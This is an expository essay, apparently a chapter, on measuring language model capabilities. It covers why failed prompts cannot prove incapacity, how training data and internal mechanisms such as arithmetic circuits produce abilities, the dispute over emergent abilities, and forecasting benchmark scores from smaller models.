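A tester can show that a model can do something by finding one prompt with which it succeeds reliably, but to show that it cannot, the tester would have to rule out every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, prompts of 20 tokens. A billion computers each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them.

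One early user of GPT-3 wrote in 2020 that sampling a model's answers can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made the same point about software testing, which can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. The GPT-3 user had often seen people announce a failure that disappeared when someone rewrote the prompt, and wanted critics to report what else they had tried.

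Repeating one prompt does not show that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails 128 times with one prompt, its chance of success with that prompt is low, but it may still do well with another. Wang and colleagues write that a model which fails despite exhaustive sampling is "fundamentally devoid" of the capability, but their example of a five-step problem suggests more caution. With a 0.24% chance of success, a model has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and Wang and colleagues remark that such a score hides the model's potential. Getting the whole solution at once would take about 411 attempts on average, while asking for one step at a time, and checking each step before going on, would take about 17.

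Still, some claims that a model cannot do something are well founded. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites mathematical work on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, showing that a transformer that has to answer immediately cannot solve many problems that require a long sequence of steps. Such a proof covers all prompts, but the limit does not apply in the same way when the model can write out intermediate steps. Without a proof, a long and varied search that fails to find a capability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and it is stronger evidence when the searchers had good reasons to expect success.

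However, if one working prompt is always enough to show a capability, every model is capable of almost anything. A prompt can contain the proof of a theorem and a request to repeat it, and any model that can copy will then produce the proof, even though the person who wrote the prompt did the mathematics. Hints raise a milder form of the same problem.

Sunehag therefore limits how much information the prompt may contain, and gives an example of how that information reduces the work a program must do. A program has to find one particular string of 20 binary digits by checking candidates in order. Without help, it may need up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 checks. Each correct digit in the prompt halves that maximum, so h digits reduce it to 2^(20−h), which is 1,024 checks for ten digits and a single check for all twenty. Two programs can be compared fairly only if they receive the same number of digits.

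Limiting the length of a prompt can keep it from containing a long proof, but not a short answer. Two-digit additions have only 199 possible results, so identifying the right one takes less than 8 bits of information, and a 20-token prompt can carry about 312. For short answers like these, it is better to fix the prompt's wording before choosing the sums. A single template used for all 10,000 sums has no room to list the answers, though it could still include instructions for adding in columns. If the model succeeds only with those instructions, it has shown that it can follow them, and anyone who reports that it can add should mention them.

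### Failing a sum because of its format

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models, because infants and animals also cannot always show what they know. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, what the person says on a given occasion. An English speaker who once says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that comparisons between people and machines should make the same distinction.

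Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but the reason may be poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows, which require only looking, and found that babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. In other cases, the failure persists after such an obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees that grow up near English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the language's grammar. According to Firestone, this made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

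Millière and Rathkopf define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, since "knowledge" may sound too human for a machine. They observe that researchers readily question a language model's successes, which may come from memorisation, but seldom question its failures in the same way, a habit they call an anthropocentric bias. In one of their examples, a model must read "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and reply with the number of the better sentence. Models often do better if the researcher instead compares the probabilities they give to the two sentences. Replying with a number is an extra demand unrelated to grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a base model cannot answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format but may show the ability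 in its probabilities. It also warns against the opposite mistake of reading human qualities into a model's output too easily.

A determined defender could use this distinction to blame every failure on performance. Millière and Rathkopf propose counting a failure against a model's competence only if it arises in the same parts of the system that explain the model's successes. This test is hard to apply from a model's answers alone, as a dispute about letter puzzles shows. Models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models do badly for other reasons. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about whether counting is part of reasoning by analogy.

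Researchers may also excuse human errors too easily. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to ignore people's slips in grammar while expecting almost perfect scores from a model. If the gap between what people know and what they do is smaller than linguists usually assume, human errors under the same test conditions should count too.

Suppose a model adds seven-digit numbers correctly when they contain commas but fails when they don't. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed this pattern to a lesser degree. There is a good case for calling this a failure of performance, because the commas contain no information about the answer and a program that cannot add could insert them. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model can add such numbers because it does so reliably under some conditions.

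On the other hand, commas help to line up the columns, and schools teach lining up columns as part of addition. A pupil who could add only after someone else had arranged the columns would not have finished learning. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, it matters where the failure arises. Perhaps the model adds groups of three digits with the same sound mechanism in both cases, but without commas that mechanism receives groups that do not match. Or perhaps commas lead the model to use a better method. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

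Firestone also recommends placing people under the machine's constraints. For a fair comparison here, people would be asked to add 830 208 0 and 352 945 6, with the digits split as they were for these models. Many would make mistakes until they regrouped the digits on paper, so the models' failure is weaker evidence that they have not learned addition.

Such a model is best described as able to add seven-digit numbers, but not yet reliably in every common notation. These are different tasks, and the model has passed only the first. A company whose spreadsheets contain no commas should go by the lower score, which is the one for numbers without commas, or write a line of code that inserts them.

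## Where the unforeseen abilities come from: training data and internal mechanisms

Researchers cannot tell from test scores whether a model that fails at sums written without commas has a poor method of adding or a good one that receives badly grouped digits. To find out, they have to study the network itself or the text it trained on. They can also look there for the origin of abilities nobody planned, and perhaps for abilities nobody has noticed yet.

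### How predicting text teaches a task

Suppose the training text contains the line "37 + 48 = 85". Nobody has marked it as an exercise in arithmetic, but the loss on the token "85" depends on how much the model can work out about the sum. The table shows this for a model that divides its probability evenly among the answers it cannot rule out:

| What the model can work out | Answers left | Probability of 85 | −ln p |
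|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a sum of two numbers below 100 comes next | 199 | 0.005 | 5.29 |
| The sum ends in 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The sum lies between 80 and 89 | 10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The sum lies between 80 and 89 and ends in 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and even a partial method of addition lowers the loss. Training can therefore reinforce a rule about last digits, or a rough estimate of the answer's size, long before the model has a complete method. Memorising one sum from the training text would lower the loss on that sum just as much, but a rule about last digits also helps with every other sum, such as 36 + 59.

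Many passages that give a model practice at addition do not look like arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a citation that names volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and ends with the year 1995. A model that has not memorised the year can get it by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. A table of costs that rise by $8,970 every month also gives practice at addition. Similarly, a web page that gives a notice in English and then in French provides practice at translation.

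This explains how a model trained on broad text can learn tasks that nobody chose to teach it, but it does not predict which tasks a particular model will learn. The web also contains plenty of five-digit sums, but GPT-3 got most sums of that size wrong.

### Recognising the task from the prompt

It also leaves open why a model can do a task when given a few examples in a prompt. Nobody trained GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples, and such lists look unlike most writing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that the ability comes from the coherence of ordinary documents. A biography of a physicist stays a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model predicts the text better if it infers the kind of document. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the document's concept.

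On their account, a prompt works in the same way. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the first two lines point to text that gives people's nationalities. As a formula:

p(next text | prompt) = sum over all concepts of p(next text | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The second factor changes quickly as examples accumulate. Suppose a model initially gives the nationality concept a probability of 1%, and each example is ten times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives (both figures are invented). The probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four. The model's predictions can match this calculation without the model carrying it out explicitly.

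The joins between examples in a prompt could also mislead the model, because they are unlike natural text. In a real biography, "German" might be followed by "physicist", but hardly ever by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the model still makes the best possible predictions if each example provides more information about the right concept than these joins can obscure.

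The proof assumes that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves from one unseen state to the next, with each state producing a token. It also assumes that the language model has learned the probabilities of its training text perfectly. Real text and real models do not meet these two conditions. In addition, the concept behind the prompt must be among those in the training text, and the separator between examples, such as a new line, must not point strongly to a wrong concept.

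Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset they generated with this structure. After training on it, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from examples in the prompt. This ability depended on the dataset's concepts. But larger models learned better from prompts than smaller ones with the same training loss, which a theory about the training text alone cannot explain.

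Some later findings fit the account well. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, cite an experiment in which shuffling the answers among the examples in a prompt barely lowered accuracy. This makes sense if the examples mainly show the model which task to do. That idea also fits GPT-3's improvement at addition when given a single solved example.

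Razeghi and colleagues also report a harder case, in which "#" replaced the word "plus" and the model GPT-J had to infer the operation from 16 examples in the prompt. It got 26.2% of additions right, compared with 88.6% when the same number of examples used "plus". Text in which "#" means addition is probably rare, so the model may have barely learned the concept it needed to select.

Other researchers have loosened the assumptions or proposed different mechanisms. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), one group dropped the restrictive conditions and showed that the error for a mixture of N transformers and a prompt of length τ is at most log(N)/τ, so doubling the prompt's length halves the maximum error. The survey also reports that transformers handled kinds of mathematical functions they had not seen in training, which goes beyond choosing from a fixed stock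 of concepts. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) describes theoretical work showing that a suitable transformer can learn from the examples in its prompt by adjusting a small internal model to fit them, though this does not establish that GPT-3 did so. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that earlier support for Xie and colleagues' view came from toy problems, and extends the view to large models in practical use.

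### Tracing abilities to their sources

Xie and colleagues knew which concepts their data contained because they had created those concepts themselves. Researchers working with real text usually start from an ability they have already observed and look for its sources.

Razeghi and colleagues chose GPT-J and two smaller models because their training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number appears in it, then gave the models additions and multiplications that combined a number below 100 with one from 1 to 50. Even the rarer of these numbers appear millions of times. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. It got 88.2% of the additions right, and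 the gap was 16.8 points.

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the difference. Small and round numbers are common and also easy to multiply by, so part of the gap might remain if every number were equally frequent. The difference of more than 20 points between accuracy for 23 and for 24 is harder to explain this way. The search of GPT-3's training data for test sums could not have detected an effect of number frequency, because it looked for whole sums and not for single numbers. A list that gave GPT-J's multiplication score as 36% would not show that the model was very good with some numbers and almost useless with others.

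A more direct test is to remove the suspected source and train again. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) did this for translation. Google's model PaLM could translate although its developers had not deliberately included translation examples in its training text. Briakou and colleagues searched that text, 780 billion tokens, for passages containing both English and one of 44 other languages. They classified 1.4% of all passages as bilingual and found that 0.34% of all passages contained at least one sentence together with its translation. They found over 30 million such sentence pairs.

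The researchers then trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the training examples. They tested translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt. Removing the passages cut the score of a model with 1 billion parameters by more than half, from 12.5 to 5.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The score of a model with 8 billion parameters fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model could apparently learn to translate from weaker hints in the remaining data, some of which may have been translations that the software had failed to remove.

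Mathematical reasoning has a less obvious source. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each of 5 million training documents, they estimated how giving that document slightly more weight in training would have changed the probability of a model's answer. They did this for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones per model.

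For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The sample did contain steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in less influential documents. For questions about the slope of a line, documents giving the method as a formula or code appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others.

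These results suggest that the models had learned procedures from the text, not just answers. But the 5 million documents were only a sample, and the full training data could include more influential documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple subtraction and multiplication. They also found that some of the similarity between questions came from the layout of the steps, though most came from the procedure.

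Later studies changed the training data instead of estimating its influence. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training models on sequences generated by simple algorithms made them better at particular algorithmic tasks, and that which tasks improved depended on the kind of sequence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extends this to larger models, which learned language, code and mathematics better after a short first stage of such training. The sequences contain no sentences or equations to memorise, so these results support the view that procedures carry over from one kind of text to another. A model's skill at mathematics may therefore come partly from text that contains no mathematics.

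For these reasons, researchers cannot infer a model's abilities from its training data. A researcher who did not already have addition in mind would not classify a reference to *Polymer* as arithmetic. Briakou and colleagues found translations because they were searching for them, and Ruis and colleagues chose mathematical tasks that they already knew the models could do. Ranking all of a model's training text for a single question with Ruis and colleagues' method also takes about as much computation as the original training.

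Even a complete list of the tasks demonstrated in the training data would not show which ones a model had learned. Briakou and colleagues trained two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on the same data. They tested both on translation into English from a group of 11 languages, including Portuguese, Russian and Chinese, with five examples in the prompt. The smaller model scored 5.7 and the larger scored 21.4.

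### Inside an addition

Researchers can investigate what a model has learned from its training text by examining the network directly, at least for simple tasks. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and artificial neurons, which process the information at each position.

To find which components help a model solve an arithmetic problem, researchers often run the model on two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". They then run the first prompt again, replacing one component's activity with its activity from the second run. If the model becomes less likely to answer the first prompt correctly, that component probably contributed to the correct answer.

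Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied this method to four models, including GPT-J and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of its arithmetic. Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. Others responded to features such as the first number being even. Each rule raised the probability of the right answer slightly, and together they usually raised it enough for the model to answer correctly.

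Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a table of memorised sums or a general algorithm. People chose the categories of rules, though, and different categories might have revealed more order.

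Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found much more order in GPT-J and two similar models. They fitted the internal activity for each number a with a straight line and four circles:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Each circle works like a clock whose hand goes round once every T numbers. To add 37 and 48 on the ten-number clock, the model adds 7/10 of a turn to 8/10, which makes one and a half turns, so the hand points to 5, the last digit of the answer. On the hundred-number clock, 37/100 and 48/100 of a turn make 85/100. That hand alone would identify 85 if the model could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are less than four degrees apart, so the faster hands help to distinguish them.

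In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two numbers to the last position. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's own activity for the first number with the fitted helix, the helix had at best 86% of the original activity's effect on the answer. They could not find the exact step at which the model combines the two helices.

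The two accounts draw on some of the same models and may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 responds to one position of the ten-number clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as waves of this kind and kept about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves play a part but think they are only some of the features involved. Whether many imperfect rules count as an algorithm is partly a matter of definition. In either case, the models can add pairs of numbers they have never seen together, but can still get some sums wrong.

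Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the model's neurons with more interpretable parts called features. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. These are the two partial rules that each lower the loss on "37 + 48 =" separately. A model's own description is a poor guide to its methods, however. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

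### One model or many

How widely such discoveries apply depends on whether a language model is more like one model or many, which Bommasani and colleagues left open. If its tasks share mechanisms, studying a few of those mechanisms could characterise many tasks. Otherwise, each task will need its own study.

The best evidence for sharing comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The feature it uses to add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in the reference to *Polymer*, in a table of astronomical measurements and in a list of costs. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction for the year in the *Polymer* reference changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. They also found sharing across languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used largely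 the same features for the meaning and different ones for the language of the answer.

Other results point the other way. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each of the four basic operations were important for that operation alone. The helix also explained some operations better than others. In GPT-J, inserting it had 95% of the full effect for subtracting 23, but only 66% for multiplying by 1.5.

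The clearest case for separate mechanisms is Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*. They divided addition into 64 tasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and looked for the attention heads that mattered in Google's small model Gemma-2-2b. The tasks fell into three groups with different sets of heads:

- both numbers have the same number of digits;
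- one of the numbers has a single digit;
- all other combinations.

The third group seemed to reuse parts from the other two. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model uses different procedures for numbers of different lengths, though they call part of their evidence preliminary.

That conclusion may be too strong. Their comparison covered attention heads, but the studies of GPT-J and Llama found that blocks of neurons do most of the adding, while attention heads mainly move information. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a larger Gemma model receives every digit as a separate token. If Gemma-2-2b does too, the digits of longer numbers are in different positions, so the model may need different heads to collect them even if it adds them the same way. The same uncertainty applies to the model that needs commas.

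In addition, some parts of the model serve many tasks, but each task combines them differently and adds parts of its own, so "one model" and "many models" are both too simple. Identifying a shared part helps to predict how errors will spread, since a fault in the feature for a 6 plus a 9 should affect dates and accounts as well as sums. But it does not show which tasks use the part. Lindsey and colleagues discovered the link with journal references by looking through passages that activated the feature, and they leave open how the model recognises that a reference calls for addition. Generalising from arithmetic to tasks such as legal argument would also be risky, because nobody has traced the mechanism there in similar detail.

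Findings about one model may also not hold for another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes small networks that learned the same mathematical task in different ways, so the researchers saw all the mechanisms only after analyzing many networks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a strong form of universality, in which separately trained models converge on the same internal representations, from a weak form, in which only some patterns recur. If only the weak form is true, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to another.

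### Abilities that outside tests miss

In the studies of addition, researchers explained an ability they already knew the model had. Finding an unknown ability is harder, and the cases that come closest to doing so are ambiguous.

Examining PaLM's training data helped correct a low estimate of its ability to translate. Briakou and colleagues noticed that translations in the data often followed the language's native name, such as "Français:", whereas testers normally wrote "French:". Using native names in prompts raised PaLM's average score for translation out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 on a 100-point scale, largely because the model answered in the right language more often. The change helped only when the prompt contained no examples. With five examples, PaLM scored 50.3 with either name, so an ordinary test had already revealed the ability.

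Lindsey and colleagues found that before Claude 3.5 Haiku started the second line of a rhyming couplet, it often had active features for words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When they inserted a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the new word in 70% of cases. The model's output showed that it could rhyme, but not that it sometimes chose the rhyme in advance. This may count as a hidden ability to plan, or simply as the way the model performs a familiar task. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

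The strongest evidence that outside tests miss something concerns factual knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then measured how often different methods ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The outside methods ranked answers by the probability the model gave them, or by how likely it was to call them true. The inside method used a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. The inside method detected 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

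For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who only sampled answers would have concluded that the model did not know these answers. But recognising an author's name is very different from writing a program or proving a theorem. A tester also has to ask the question and supply the correct answer, so the method cannot find an ability that nobody has thought of.

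## Can abilities be predicted from smaller models?

Before they train a large model, developers usually train several small ones on similar text. If an ability grew steadily with size, they could test the small models and extend the trend in their scores to predict the large model's score. They would then know something about the large model before training it, whereas researchers who study a network's neurons have to wait until it is trained.

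### A smooth total and uneven parts

Developers can predict a large model's loss well by extending the trend from smaller models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and other researchers showed that the loss follows a power law when developers increase a model's parameters, training text and training computation together. Every tenfold increase in computation then cuts the loss by the same percentage. If the cut were 10% (an invented figure), a loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.70, then 2.43, then 2.19. A company can therefore estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it. It can also spot mistakes, because a large model that does no better than a small one may well have a bug.

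*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that specific abilities do not improve as regularly as the loss does. It compared the loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

The loss can be predictable while the abilities are not, because it is an average over everything in the text. Suppose that somebody sorted every token under exactly one task. Then

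total loss = w₁ × L₁ + w₂ × L₂ + … + wₙ × Lₙ

where L₁ is the average loss on the tokens of task 1, and w₁ is the share of all tokens that belong to that task. Now suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that the loss on these tokens falls from 3 to 0.1. The model then typically gives the right token a probability of about 90% instead of 5%, which any user would notice. But the total loss falls by only

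0.000001 × (3 − 0.1) = 0.0000029

Cotra and Denain estimate 0.022 a year for OpenAI's models before 2026, which is about 7,600 times as large. Someone watching only the total could not tell that the model had learned to add.

If thousands of abilities appeared suddenly, each at a different model size, their tiny contributions could still add up to a smooth curve. We therefore can't tell from a smooth curve whether the separate tasks improve smoothly or suddenly, and have to look at test scores instead.

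In one example that Ganguli and colleagues took from GPT-3's arithmetic test, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar pattern on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, a little better than guessing, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. In a third example, from Google's models for writing programs, the jump was smaller. The share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

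It is hard to say how sudden the jump in addition was, because the steepest rise came between the GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3 family had no model between those sizes. The ability may have grown gradually in between. Still, a developer who had seen only the scores up to 8% would have had little reason to expect 80% from the next model.

### Recommending films and predicting crimes

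Ganguli and colleagues also ran two experiments. The first tested whether language models could recommend films, using a public collection of about a million ratings from one to five stars. Each prompt gave a person's age, gender, occupation and up to 500 earlier ratings, and the model had to predict the person's rating of another film. The researchers averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each.

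The prediction error fell smoothly as the models got larger, from 1.06 for the smallest to 0.94 for the largest. Random guessing gives an error of 1.91, and predicting each film's average rating for every viewer gives 0.98. The best specialised system had an error of 0.82, but it was trained on about a hundred times as many ratings.

Ganguli and colleagues extended the line and calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system. They concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models as recommendation systems in this way for several years. They added that better algorithms could shift the line, and that an experiment with a fine-tuned model might have justified the expense. A forecast so far beyond the data is too uncertain to take literally, but it could save a company money, and making it did not require knowing how the model would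 judge a particular film.

In the second experiment, Ganguli and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict if a defendant would commit another crime, a task they think language models should not do at all. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, along with their risk scores from a proprietary program called COMPAS. Each prompt gave 50 examples with known outcomes, then described a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record and asked whether the person would reoffend within two years. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

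Accuracy rose with size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. The larger models were also more biased. Among people who did not reoffend, the largest model wrongly predicted a new crime 1.5 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. When the prompt included the defendant's race, the ratio was 2.21, compared with 1.92 for COMPAS, although the model made fewer such errors than COMPAS for both groups.

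Ganguli and colleagues warn that crime records of this kind contain many errors and biases, so the results may have little bearing on real courts. They also note that they examined only two of many measures of fairness, and that no single algorithm can satisfy all of them at once. Their main point is that the models could do the task at all. No developer had set out to build a language model that assesses defendants, and nobody would have known about this ability without writing the prompt.

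### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scoring

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call these sudden gains emergent abilities, which they define as abilities that larger models have and smaller models do not. They write that nobody can therefore predict these abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points to a list of 137 emergent abilities.

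The definition depends on how testers decide that a small model does not have an ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Many tests give a point only for a completely correct answer. Suppose that a sum has a four-digit answer and that the model gets each digit right independently, with the same probability:

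| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Chance that all four are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.2% |
| 0.40 | 1.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.60 | 2.4 | 13% |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 81% |

As models get larger, the number of digits they get right in arithmetic problems rises steadily, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement with size looked much smoother.

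The same calculation makes the jump in three-digit addition look smaller. If every answer had four digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to getting 32%, 53% and 95% of the digits right. That is still a large improvement, but the small models no longer appear unable to add at all. These percentages are rough, because half of the answers have fewer digits, GPT-3's tokens often contain several digits, and a model that makes one mistake in a sum is more likely to make another.

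If the chance of getting each digit right improves steadily, as Schaeffer argues, forecasters can extend that curve and convert the result into the score they care about. The jump in that score still matters. A shop that adds up bills needs the whole total to be right and can't use a model that gets three digits out of four, so for the shop the ability does arrive quickly.

Partial credit is also much easier to give for a sum than for most other tasks. An answer of 1,043 is clearly close to 1,053, but a proof with one false step may be almost finished or completely misguided. A forecaster has to choose how to give partial credit before seeing the large model, while researchers who explain a jump afterwards can try several measures.

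Some jumps remain even when researchers use smoother measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Wei and colleagues had considered whether the choice of measure explained part of the effect, and that Steinhardt and others later found emergent abilities with continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss instead of their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, even when performance was scored with continuous measures. Small networks can also learn an algorithmic task abruptly during a single training run, so a sudden change inside a larger model is plausible.

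Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem, because the score depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and each wrong one at most 0.25. A larger model gives the right option 0.40 but gives one tempting wrong option 0.45. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score would therefore also require forecasting the probability of every wrong option, and these probabilities fluctuate as models grow.

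The scoring therefore explains many but not all of the sudden gains, probably including much of the one in arithmetic. When scoring explains a jump that looks unpredictable, the improvement may be predictable on a different measure.

### Forecasting a score

The most common methods fit an S-shaped curve to the scores of weaker models. Suppose three models of increasing strength score 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9% on a test. These scores lie on the flat part of the curve, but the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rises steadily from −4 to −3 to −2. If it keeps rising by one at each step, the next three models will score 27%, 50% and 73%. A forecaster can predict the steep part of the curve from the flat part if the early scores are accurate and the curve has the assumed shape.

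In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) derived a measure of model strength from the benchmark scores of about a hundred existing models, so they did not have to train any themselves. A few numbers accounted for most of the differences among the models on ordinary benchmarks. Within a family of models, these numbers rose steadily with the amount of training computation. Scores on more complex tasks followed an S-shaped curve as the numbers rose. By fitting this curve to weaker models, the researchers could predict the scores of stronger ones, including on several tasks that others had called emergent.

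*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. One can forecast an agent's score directly from the model's release date or training computation. One can also first forecast a general measure of the model's strength, such as a rating from head-to-head comparisons, and then convert it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The second method allows for models that are stronger or weaker than their size suggests. Any forecast from a release date assumes that developers will keep improving their models at the same pace.

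None of these curves helps if every existing model scores zero, because infinitely many S-shaped curves start with a row of zeros. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and found that the jump in scores appeared at a smaller model size than with prompts alone. With more fine-tuning data, it appeared at a still smaller size. They used this relationship to estimate where the jump would occur without fine-tuning. In some cases, they could correctly predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That range is modest, since the full GPT-3 took about 13 times as much computation as the next largest model in its family.

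Forecasts for ordinary benchmarks have had mixed results. One team used small models to predict the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. On four, the predictions were within two percentage points of the actual scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points, partly because scores on those tasks fluctuated even between neighbouring stages of the same training run.

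*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data on how task performance changes with the loss and found a close fit to a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. It also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the whole trend. A curve that predicted one test well is therefore weak evidence that the next test will behave the same way. Forecasters can check whether it does by hiding the scores of the largest existing models and trying to predict them from the rest.

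### The loss as a measure of ability

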